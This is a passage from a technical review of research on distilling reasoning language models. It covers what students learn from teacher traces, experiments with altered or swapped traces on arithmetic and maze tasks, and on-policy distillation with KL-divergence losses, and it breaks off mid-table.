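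Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation adds new skills or changes the old ones. This fits the earlier finding that distillation, but not reinforcement learning, let a 7-billion-parameter model solve more problems even when given many attempts. The gap was easier to close for the larger R1 students than for the smallest, perhaps because larger starting models can already do more of what R1 does.

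Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure for R1 students could also reflect a failure of their method. They found their directions by training the starting model to produce the reasoning model's next token. If R1's style is very different from the starting model's, pushing the model along a single direction may be too crude to reproduce that style, even if the model already has the underlying skill.

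### Hesitation that a student can do without

Hu, Ward and colleagues (*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, 2026) examined what distillation changed inside the 7-billion-parameter R1 student. A transformer's MLP layers sit between its attention layers and process each position in the text separately. When they put the starting model's MLP layers back into the student, the student showed little sign of long reasoning, so much of what it had learned must depend on changes to those layers. They then approximated these changes with about 229,000 simple features.

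A language model sorted a sample of 7,000 features by the text that activated them. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science or programming, and 8.6% related to distinctive reasoning behaviour. The count is rough, and a few features can matter more than thousands of others, but it suggests that the student learned a good deal about the subject matter from R1's traces, as well as a manner of reasoning.

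The researchers traced hesitation words, such as "wait", to 2.4% of the features. When they removed these features from their approximation of the student, its responses became less than half as long, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the student itself also shortened its responses and lowered accuracy only slightly. Much of the student's hesitation is therefore text that it is likely to produce but doesn't need. Liu and colleagues' method could not have shown this, because it measures how likely a sentence is, not the effect of removing it.

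In very small students, the copied manner can even do harm. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, trained students of about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on long solutions to competition problems. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that keeps all changes to the model in a few small matrices, and looked for the part of those changes linked to hesitation and long monologues. On average over nine combinations of teacher and student, the results on 200 MATH-500 problems were:

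| Student | Hesitation words per 1,000 words | Tokens per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 0.4 | 813 | 26.9% |
| After distillation | 22.0 | 4,820 | 13.9% |
| After distillation, cut off early | 15.0 | 1,076 | 16.0% |
| After distillation, with that part removed | 0.6 | 1,075 | 24.7% |

Removing the hesitant manner restored most of the lost accuracy. Stopping the student early did not, because a response cut off in the middle often has no answer yet. Kim and colleagues may not have isolated thinking in particular, though. In five of the nine combinations, removing the strongest part of the changes, whatever its function, suppressed the hesitation about as well. In those five and one other, the edited student also behaved much as it had before distillation, so the removal may simply have undone most of what it had learned. The students had little training data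 and often got stuck in loops, so the harm probably doesn't extend to the larger R1 students, which gained a great deal from their traces.

### Effort compared with people's

Trace length is a doubtful measure of reasoning if a student can lose half its trace and still answer correctly. Yet Hu and colleagues rely largely on it to claim that R1's students only mimic their teacher. In their study of 14 models on six tasks, the correlation between trace length and people's response times was 0.64 for R1 and 0.34 for its students. They compare the students to a man in a Chinese idiom who tries to copy the elegant walk of the people of Handan and forgets how to walk himself.

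The second half of the idiom is harder to support. The students' correlation was below the 0.53 of the instruction-tuned models, which Hu and colleagues treat as the models the students started from. But this was true only of the 70-billion-parameter Llama student, so the study cannot show that the other five lost a sense of difficulty they once had. The students were also more accurate than the instruction-tuned models, averaging 90.0% against 85.7%.

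Hu and colleagues also compared the students with R1 directly. They standardized the lengths within each task, so the comparison measured only which problems received more effort than others. The students' patterns had an average correlation of 0.32 with R1's, compared with 0.39 for the instruction-tuned models, which had not trained on this collection of traces, although the difference could be chance. The students wrote about as much as R1 overall, but they did not write more on the same problems. This comparison is better evidence about what R1 passed on than the comparison with people, because it doesn't assume that a good reasoner must divide its effort as people do.

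That assumption comes from *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, which found that a reasoning model's trace length predicts people's response times, both within and across problem types. But good reasoning doesn't require humanlike timing. A calculator, unlike a person, takes about as long to compute 7 × 8 as 978 × 431, and it gets both right. Conversely, a student could learn to write more whenever a problem looks hard without using the additional text.

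The resemblance to people also fails when one compares several attempts at the same problem. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that reasoning models write more when they get a problem wrong than when they get it right, whereas people spend less time on their failed attempts. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that harder questions need longer traces, but that shorter attempts at the same question are more likely to be correct. Some of the extra text a model writes on hard problems is therefore a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong.

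Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran two GPT-OSS models at three levels of reasoning effort and found that the match with human response times did not depend on the level. This suggests that training determines the pattern and that the amount of text matters less. The result is at least consistent with a difference between R1 and its students.

Trace length is easier to interpret when the teacher's procedure is known exactly. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a network from scratch on the traces of A*, a search program that finds the shortest route through a maze. An A* trace records every square the program considers, so its length is proportional to the amount of search. After training on 500,000 mazes of one type, the network found a valid route in 80% of new mazes of that type, and its traces were roughly as long as A*'s.

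On grids without any walls, the same network found a route in only 5 of 100 cases, and it sometimes kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. On mazes built in an unfamiliar style, the correlation between the lengths of its traces and the true ones was 0.02, according to *Beyond Semantics* (2025). The network had produced traces of suitable length on familiar mazes without learning a search that worked elsewhere. Palod and colleagues attribute the match in length on familiar mazes to approximate recall of the training data.

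Such a mismatch is strong evidence that the network was not running A*, because anything that runs A* must write traces of the right length. R1 students have no comparable requirement to match human response times. Hu and colleagues' results therefore support the claim that the students failed to learn how R1 divides its effort, but leave open whether the students reason. Palod and colleagues' results also suggest caution about relying on R1's high correlation, since a match on familiar kinds of problems can disappear on others.

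### Recognizing the teacher

Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, looked for transfer in the student's attention. Earlier research had found that a few sentences in a trace, often plans or expressions of doubt, have an unusually large influence on what follows. The researchers distilled a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with the 7-billion-parameter R1 student as the teacher. Both models read 128 of the teacher's traces. For each model, the researchers ranked the sentences by how much attention they received from later ones, using the attention heads that concentrate most on a few sentences.

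On competition mathematics, distillation raised the correlation between the student's and teacher's rankings of sentences by importance from 0.70 to 0.78. On exam questions from many subjects, it rose from 0.67 to 0.71. The two models shared roughly 2.5 of their five top-ranked sentences per mathematics trace before distillation and 2.9 after it. Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student learns from the teacher which sentences matter, but most of the agreement must come from what the two models had already learned separately, or from the text itself. The study did not compare this student with one trained by a different teacher, so the rest may come from practice with reasoning traces in general.

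A clearer mark of the teacher appears in the probabilities a student gives to its teacher's text. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, used them to find out which of several candidates had taught a given student. They collect each candidate's response y, with m tokens, to a question x and calculate

f = (1/m) · [ log p_student(y | x) − log p_reference(y | x) ]

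where the reference is an earlier version of the student, ideally its starting model. Suppose the average log probability of R1's text rises from −0.9 in the reference to −0.5 in the student, and that of another candidate's text from −0.7 to −0.6. R1 then scores 0.4 and the other candidate 0.1, so R1 is the likely teacher. Without the reference, the method often chose the wrong candidate, because some models' text is simply easier to predict. Liu and colleagues include the starting model for the same reason, but they apply the comparison to text the student has written, whereas here the text comes from the candidate teachers.

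Rawat and colleagues correctly picked R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of all six R1 students and of s1.1-32B, another model trained on R1's traces. When they used only R1's final answers, they identified it for none of the seven. R1 then came out ahead in 0.5% of individual comparisons, versus the 10% expected from guessing. If the other candidates' text still included some reasoning, the comparison was uneven and doesn't prove that final answers contain no sign of the teacher. But it does show that R1 was easy to recognize because of its reasoning text.

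A student needs to learn very little before it can be recognized as R1's. In a controlled experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter student, Rawat and colleagues could identify each of three teachers after only 32 training examples. So few examples can hardly have taught the student much mathematics, and it had probably picked up mostly wording and layout.

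## Changing the traces to find what the student needs from them

A student can pick up some of its teacher's wording from a few dozen examples, so wording alone probably isn't what makes distillation work. To find out what does, researchers have altered the teacher's traces before training and then tested the students. Some made the steps wrong or reordered them, some paired each problem with another problem's trace, and others varied the length of the traces or the model that wrote them.

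### Wrong digits and shuffled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct solutions to mathematics problems, written by the teacher, a preview version of the reasoning model QwQ-32B. They then repeated the training with altered data. To damage the content, they used solutions with wrong answers, replaced digits at random or removed phrases such as "wait". To damage the order, they had another language model split each trace into steps at each change of direction or self-check, then shuffled or deleted steps, or replaced them with steps from other problems.

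| Traces used for training | Average on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.2% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces ending in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

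(The paper lists an average of 56.7% for the starting model, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that students need the structure of a trace and that the content of individual steps has little effect. Students trained on shuffled traces did learn the style of reasoning. They wrote more than students trained on ordered traces, and over 92% of their responses opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. But they gained only 2 points over the starting model, compared with 12 for students trained on correct traces.

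The results on content are weaker than they look. With 70% of the digits randomly replaced, the right digit still appeared 37% of the time (30% + 7%), because a random replacement leaves one digit in ten unchanged. Each wrong digit appeared only 7% of the time, so the right one was still the most probable and the student could go on writing it. With every digit replaced, all ten became equally likely, and the student could hardly solve anything.

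*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that students with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters often learned more from model-written traces that ended in wrong answers than from correct solutions written by people. It suggests this is because many of the steps in those traces are correct and reusable, and because the text is closer to what the student would write.

Shuffling the steps also separates results from the work they depend on. In the problem about √(n⁴ + 17²), R1's trace factors 17² and then finds n = 12. If the result comes before the factoring, the student is trained to guess "n = 12" with nothing to derive it from. The experiment therefore shows that each step has to follow from text the student has already written, but it doesn't show that the content of the steps is unimportant.

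Students may not need every step of a trace. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), replacing the middle of a trace made the final answer easier for a model to predict, while replacing the beginning or the end made it harder. The paper suggests that models can fill in a redundant middle themselves.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Shuffled steps still concern the right problem. *Beyond Semantics* tested training a student on complete, orderly traces from other problems, using the A* traces described earlier on mazes of 30 by 30 squares.

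A* keeps a list of squares it has reached but not yet explored, and scores each one by

f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. It repeatedly explores from the square with the lowest score, adding that square's free neighbours to the list, until it gets to the goal.

Suppose the goal is in column 2, row 5, and the search has just reached column 1, row 4, one step from the start. Then g = 1, h = 1 + 1 = 2 and f = 3. The trace records this as "create 1 4 c1 c2", and adds "close 1 4 c1 c2" when A* explores from that square. A checking program can replay the trace line by line. It rejects the trace if a step enters a wall, moves to a square that isn't adjacent or closes a square that isn't on the list. It also rejects the trace if the search leads to a different route from the one the student gives.

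The researchers trained networks of about 380 million parameters, starting from random values, on 500,000 mazes each. One group learned the A* trace and then the route. For another, the researchers swapped the traces between mazes, so that each maze came with its own correct route but a trace from an unrelated maze. A third group learned routes alone. The networks trained either on mazes without loops, generated by a method called Wilson's algorithm, or on grids with randomly placed walls. The share of new mazes for which they gave a valid route was:

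| Training data | Wilson mazes | Kruskal mazes | Depth-first mazes | Random-walk caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, routes only | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson mazes, correct traces | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson mazes, swapped traces | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
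| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

Like Wilson mazes, Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, while the caves have loops and open areas. Students trained on swapped traces did better than those trained on correct ones in nine of the ten comparisons, although they never wrote a valid trace. The student trained on correct traces from Wilson mazes solved none of the caves or random-wall grids, which is further evidence that it had not learned A*.

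Even students trained on correct traces sometimes gave a valid route after an invalid trace. Invalid traces preceded 2% of the Wilson student's valid routes and 19% of the random-wall student's, each on its own type of maze. In a separate experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, the share was 12% on mazes of familiar difficulty and 48% on mazes that required much longer searches.

These mismatches are weaker evidence than the swapped traces, because the checker rejects a trace for a single error. A trace of 3,000 tokens contains about 600 operations. If a student got each one right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, only 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 55% of its traces would be free of errors. The student can also use the maze itself when it writes the route, so an error in the trace does not necessarily make the route wrong.

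Reinforcement learning that rewarded the random-wall student for valid routes raised its accuracy on random-wall grids from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its valid routes with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

They also tried swapping only some of the traces. Accuracy first fell as the swapped share grew, then recovered as that share approached 100%. They infer that consistency matters more than meaning. Another possible explanation is that a student trained on mixed traces learns to rely on its trace because it is sometimes informative, and then makes mistakes when it isn't, whereas a student trained only on irrelevant traces can learn to ignore them.

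It is still surprising that irrelevant traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 10.0% to 83.3%. They may have provided extra training, like the scrambled rationales of 2024, since predicting lines of any A* trace teaches a network which squares are neighbours. They may also have provided extra computation. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that meaningless filler tokens let transformers solve some problems they could not solve otherwise. For example, a network could check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero by testing a different combination at each filler position. Replacing the trained student's trace with filler would help distinguish these explanations.

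### Longer chains of calculation

Irrelevant traces did not help in a follow-up on arithmetic. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used a program that generates school mathematics problems and records which quantities depend on which. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs the marsh contains. A correct trace finds 21 manatees, each with 21 glands and 39 organs in total, and then multiplies 21 by 39. The problems keep only the remainder after division by 23, so the answer is 14.

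Their networks had 124 million parameters, again started from random values, and trained on problems with up to 15 operations. In some versions the researchers jumbled the tokens in the first sentences of each trace:

| Traces used for training | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences jumbled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
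| First 30% of sentences jumbled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Training on swapped traces didn't help students solve familiar problems. Puduppully and colleagues emphasize that these students solved 82% of them, but students trained without any traces solved 88%. On longer problems, both groups did little better than a program that always answers zero, which would score about 15%.

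The two tasks probably differ because of the answer that follows the trace. A route is a list of moves, so the maze student can work step by step while writing it. An arithmetic answer is a single number, so a long calculation has to take place in the trace. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) supports this distinction by proving that blank tokens let a transformer do more work in parallel but, unlike written steps, don't let it handle problems that must be solved in sequence. A trace about another problem should work much like blank tokens, because it contains no results for the current one.

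A trace doesn't have to be readable to be useful. Jumbling the first tenth of the sentences did no damage, even on long problems. The names and numbers were still there, and the student could apparently use them in any order. Students trained on correct traces also wrote more invalid ones as the problems got longer. Among correct answers, the share with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23, and in half of those invalid traces a reader couldn't spot any error without going back to the problem.

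The researchers also changed the goal, keeping the text of each problem but asking about an earlier quantity, such as the manatee's salivary glands. Every training question had asked for the last quantity in the chain, so a student could appear to select the relevant steps when it was only calculating everything on the way to the end. In problems with many irrelevant facts, the share of correct solutions that contained unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6% after the change. Almost all of these steps led to the original goal. The student therefore adapted to the new question in about nine out of ten correct solutions. In the others it took steps it no longer needed, like the maze student that collects a key for an open door.

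### Whether a trace works as an argument

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue from the maze experiments and similar evidence that researchers should stop calling traces reasoning or thinking. They say people are wrong to take an "aha" in a trace as a sign of insight, because a language model has no lasting internal state that could change at that moment. Its next pass differs only in having one more token to read. They accept that traces improve answers and that some passages may happen to make sense, but they object to treating the text as a reliable account of how the model got its answer.

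They suggest thinking of a trace as a learned addition to the prompt. For a task T, the model generates some text A such that

P(correct answer | T and A) > P(correct answer | T)

In this formula, A doesn't have to mean anything to a person. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), most of the students learned best from R1's traces and worst from traces a program constructed to be correct, yet people found R1's traces the hardest to follow. Kambhampati and colleagues also report that showing people a trace makes them more likely to accept a wrong answer.

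The best reply starts from the same fact about the model's state. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and may add only one word each time. Whatever the person needs later has to be on the board. A model that needs more than one pass depends on its trace in the same way, so the trace can be essential to the reasoning without being an explanation of it.

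Their example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, each from the ones before it. The program needs the earlier numbers to find 42, but they don't show the rule. It could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. The program would work just as well, but the list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would mislead anyone who took it literally.

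The arithmetic experiment supports this reply. With 20 operations, correct traces raised accuracy from 18.0% to 83.3%. Puduppully and colleagues, who include Kambhampati, conclude that the meaning of traces matters for generalization.

Large pretrained models also use the content of their traces. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on questions about a set of paragraphs. It replaced the correct answer in the model's own trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph, while the model could still read all the evidence. This made between 40% and 64% of previously correct answers wrong, and in roughly a third of cases the model gave the inserted title as its answer. Deleting a step made only 5% to 16% wrong. *Thought Anchors* (2025) had a model continue from a given sentence and from one with a different meaning, then compared the final answers, using 100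 continuations. A few sentences, typically those where the model planned or backtracked, had much more influence than the rest.

This helps to reconcile the maze results with those of Li, Cao and colleagues. A swapped maze trace is coherent but irrelevant to its maze, whereas a trace pieced together from many different problems is both irrelevant and incoherent. The students also differed in pretraining. When a network starts from random values and sees only swapped traces, nothing in training pushes it to make its route depend on them. A pretrained student has already learned from ordinary text that later sentences depend on earlier ones, and a few thousand examples won't undo that, so misplaced steps mislead it. But pretraining can't fully explain the difference, because *Beyond Semantics* reports broadly similar results for a pretrained Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. The type of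 task probably matters too, since pretraining teaches a model much less about lines of coordinates than about sentences on geometry.

Some parts of a trace are still habit. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in the later training data of Olmo-3-7B, an open model. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) finds that such openings come to trigger reasoning, and that editing the training data changes which openings have this effect. So a student may start reasoning because of a learned association, and then depend on the results it writes down.

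### Shorter traces and weaker teachers

If students build on the steps they write, a trace should teach them little when its steps are too hard to build on. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested this by training models of different sizes on solutions to the same 7,500 competition problems. In one comparison, the students learned either long traces from the preview version of QwQ-32B or short solutions from an ordinary model of the same size. In the other, they learned ordinary solutions from a teacher with either 72 billion or 3 billion parameters. The average scores of the Qwen2.5 students on five mathematics tests were:

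| Student's size (billions of parameters) | Long traces | Short solutions | 72-billion teacher | 3-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| 1.5 | 27.0% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| 3 | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| 7 | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
| 14 | 59.2% | 54.3% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
| 32 | 73.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 53.0% |

Long traces helped only students with at least 7 billion parameters. The smaller teacher was clearly better only for the smallest student. Mixing one part long traces with four parts short solutions raised the 3-billion-parameter student's score to 45.9%, higher than with either kind alone.

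Small students already specialized in mathematics did better with long traces, so Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that the others lacked mathematical knowledge. Training most changed the probability of words such as "wait" and "But", which suggests that students learn the style of a long trace more easily than its content. The tests also used the most probable token at every step, which can cause students to get stuck in loops when they write long traces.

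A small model can still learn from long traces if it gets enough of them and starts with suitable knowledge. The 3-billion-parameter student scored only 3.3% on AIME 2024 after training on long traces, while DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, trained on about a hundred times as many examples, scored 28.9%.

Larger students don't always benefit from the strongest teacher either. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, trained five students on traces from each of 11 teachers, using the same 5,000 mathematics problems. They repeated each pairing three times. Four of the teachers gave these results, again averaged over several mathematics tests:

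| Teacher (its own score) | Qwen3, 14 billion | Llama-3.1, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion (91.1%) | 77.1% | 28.1% | 47.3% | 55.8% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, 235 billion (91.2%) | 71.8% | 22.0% | 45.0% | 53.4% | 26.4% |
| QwQ-32B (85.2%) | 77.4% | 27.1% | 52.0% | 61.2% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, 4 billion (87.3%) | 76.8% | 28.2% | 51.8% | 61.9% | 33.3% |

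QwQ-32B was a better teacher than the 235-billion-parameter model for all five students. It also beat R1 for four of them, though its lead with the largest student was negligible. The 4-billion-parameter teacher did about as well as QwQ-32B. A shared origin may have helped the Qwen teachers, but it can't explain why the largest Qwen teacher did worse than the smallest.

Yang and colleagues looked for a way to predict which traces suit a student before training it. They give the trace to the student and record each token's probability p and its rank, which is 1 for the token the student considers most probable, 2 for the next, and so on. They then calculate the rank-surprisal ratio

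RSR = Σₖ rank(tₖ) / Σₖ −log p(tₖ)

A token with a probability of 90% and rank 1 gives 1 / 0.11 ≈ 9.5. A token with a probability of 10% and rank 2 gives 2 / 2.3 ≈ 0.9, and one with a probability of 0.1% and rank 200 gives 200 / 6.9 ≈ 29. A low ratio therefore means that the student gives the teacher's token a low probability but still ranks it near the top. The teachers whose traces had the lowest ratios tended to produce the best students, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 in absolute value, so students seem to learn most from steps that are unfamiliar but still close to what they would write themselves.

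### Steps that a student can repeat but not use

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, test more directly whether a step is within reach. Before any distillation, they show the student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and let it finish the rest four times from each point. A solution's recoverability is the share of these 12 attempts that end in the right answer:

R = (1/12) · Σ_f Σₖ correct(f, k)

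where f is the fraction shown and k numbers the attempts.

If m is the root in the √(n⁴ + 17²) problem, the solution might start by rewriting m² = n⁴ + 17² as (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289. A student that understands the purpose of this step will look for two numbers whose product is 289, choose 1 and 289, and find m = 145 and n² = 144. Another student could learn to write the same equation after seeing it in many traces, but not know how to continue. Both students would have equally low training loss on that line. The recoverability test supplies the line and measures only what the student can do with it.

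Li, Guo and colleagues tested three Qwen3 students on 1,000 correct solutions. They chose 500 that the smallest student was likely to succeed on and 500 that it was likely to fail on, and matched the two groups by length.

| Student's size (billions of parameters) | All solutions | Solutions hard for the smallest student | Solutions easy for the smallest student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 71.0% | 48.0% | 94.0% |
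| 1.7 | 85.5% | 72.5% | 98.4% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 84.8% | 99.1% |

The smallest student failed about half of its attempts to finish the hard solutions, although the part it had read was correct. Its gap between the easy and hard groups was 66 points after a quarter of the solution, 49 after half and 23 after three quarters. If a student fails when given a little of the solution but succeeds when given more, it probably lacks a skill needed for the steps in between. If it fails even after three quarters, it can't use that line of reasoning at all, and copying the solution may teach it to write steps that don't lead to an answer.

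Success is harder to interpret, because the student may have been able to solve the problem without help, or three quarters of a solution may have left it little to do beyond taking a square root. Comparing its success with and without the opening steps would show how much it used them. Changing 289 to another number in those steps would show whether the student follows them or recalls a familiar solution.

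The same weakness can remain after training. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, a 1-billion-parameter Llama student fine-tuned on correct traces often wrote a correct trace and then a wrong answer. This happened in up to 95% of cases on one set of questions but only 5.5% on another, so the form of the answer may be part of the cause.

More information from the teacher can help the student with the hard steps. Li, Guo and colleagues compared ordinary copying with training the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token. Matching raised accuracy by 15.8 points more than copying did when the training solutions were hard for the student to continue, and by 8.8 points more when they were not.

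## Students corrected on their own attempts

Most of the trace students described so far learned to continue from steps that a teacher had written, but in use they have to continue from their own. If such a student makes an error, such as writing that 17² is 279, it reaches a state that a careful teacher's traces never contain, and its training has done little to prepare it for the next step. Similarly, a student that has copied routes through the maze may take one wrong step into a corridor that none of those routes enters. It has no stored move for that square and may well go wrong again.

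Researchers who train game players and robots by imitation call this problem compounding errors. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Suppose a task has T steps, each of which costs between 0 (done well) and 1 (done badly). If ε is the chance that the student departs from the teacher in a state the teacher would reach, the expected total cost J satisfies

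J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + ε · T²

With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the extra loss can be as high as 0.001 × 100² = 10. The number of steps is squared because the student can make a mistake at any step, and a single mistake can spoil all the steps after it. In a task where this happens, the student has about a 10% chance of making a mistake and then loses about half of the steps on average, so its expected loss is about 5, half the bound.

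The remedy is to let the student act and have the teacher correct it. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon ask the teacher what it would have done in each state the student reached. They add these answers to the training data, retrain the student and repeat. Apart from a small remainder, the bound becomes

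J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + u · ε · T

Here ε is the error rate in the states the student reaches, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. If the teacher can always recover at a cost of 1, the extra cost is at most 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. If some mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The student's states may also be harder than the teacher's, which would raise its error rate above 0.001.

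This method beat earlier ones at steering a car in a racing game, where the teacher was a person, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a near-optimal planner. The Mario student is another example of amortized planning, but its training data also included what the planner would do after the student's mistakes.

Correcting a student on its own attempts exposes it to new states, but only within the same problems. If every door in the training problems is locked, the corrections are as consistent with a student that has memorized "key, then door" as with one that plans.

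### Scoring the student's text token by token

Alexander Lin and colleagues applied this idea to networks that generate text in 2020. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues established it for language models in 2023 as on-policy distillation, with a method called GKD. In 2025 the Qwen team used it for the smaller Qwen3 models, and Thinking Machines Lab presented it as a practical way to train reasoning models. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) names GLM-5, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the later models whose developers used it or a version with several teachers.

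The student receives a question x and writes a response y. The teacher reads this response without writing anything, and at each position it gives its own probability for every possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities p closer to the teacher's probabilities q, and the updated student writes new responses. The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, averaged over the m tokens of the response:

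L = (1/m) Σⱼ Σₖ p(k | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) · log [ p(k | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) / q(k | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) ]

Swapping p and q gives the forward KL divergence. Ordinary distillation from a teacher's probabilities minimizes this divergence, because cross-entropy differs from it only by a term that doesn't depend on the student.

To save computation, many developers score only the token that the student actually wrote:

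Aⱼ = log q(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) − log p(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

Training makes a token more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the student has just finished a calculation and the next token can only be "Wait", which starts a check, or "So", which starts a conclusion. The teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 60% and "So" 40%, while the student gives them 10% and 90%. The reverse KL divergence is 0.1·ln(0.1/0.6) + 0.9·ln(0.9/0.4) ≈ 0.55. The score is ln(0.4/0.9) ≈ −0.81 if the student writes "So" and ln(0.6/0.1) ≈ 1.79 if it writes "Wait".

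The forward KL divergence is 0.75 in this example. The choice between the two matters most when the student almost never writes what the teacher prefers, as Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers*, show by working out how strongly each loss pushes up the raw score of a token k:

reverse: p(k) · ( log [ q(k) / p(k) ] + D)   forward: q(k) − p(k)

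where D is the reverse KL divergence at that position. If the teacher's probability of "Wait" stays at 60%, the push is:

| Student's probability of "Wait" | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.007 | 0.60 |

Reverse KL is good at removing what the teacher would not write, but it gives a student that never starts checking its work almost no training signal to do so.

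### Problems the teacher never solves

Li and colleagues varied one condition at a time to find out what this training passes on. Most of their students were R1 students, and several of their teachers were R1 students that other developers had trained further. For example, JustRL-1.5B is the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student after reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the two form a same-origin pair. Polaris-7B is likewise a further-trained version of the 7-billion-parameter R1 student, so it forms a cross-origin pair with the smaller one.

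Each teacher attempted every problem in a large mathematics collection four times. The researchers then built three training sets of 25,000 problems each: one of problems the teacher solved all four times, one of problems it never solved, and one chosen at random. For every teacher-student pair tested, the three sets produced students with nearly the same accuracy on six English mathematics tests. School problems and extremely hard problems each gave over 80% of the gain from the ordinary mixture. Leaving out problems the student already reliably solved added only about half a point.

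Li and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation transfers the teacher's reasoning behaviour, not its answers to particular problems. Students can't have learned the answers from a teacher that rarely reached them. Fixed traces with wrong final answers had already proved almost as useful as correct ones. But "never solved" here means that the teacher failed all four attempts, and a teacher that solves a problem 20% of the time fails four times in a row 41% of the time. A teacher that can't finish a problem may also be able to identify a sensible next step, which is all that scoring requires.

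Students trained only on short English problems also improved on Chinese ones, and on chains of two or four problems in which the answer to one feeds into the next. They came close to a same-origin teacher's accuracy on all of these, but gained less from a cross-origin teacher. Light-R1-14B was more accurate than Polaris-7B, yet it produced a much weaker 7-billion-parameter student, which hardly improved on the chains.

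Programming showed the same contrast. With a same-origin teacher, students trained on mathematics prompts did about as well at programming as students trained on programming prompts. With a cross-origin teacher, programming prompts remained clearly better. The reverse direction works too. When JustRL-1.5B scored its sibling's responses only to science questions and to tests of following instructions, the student's mathematics improved greatly:

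| Accuracy | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
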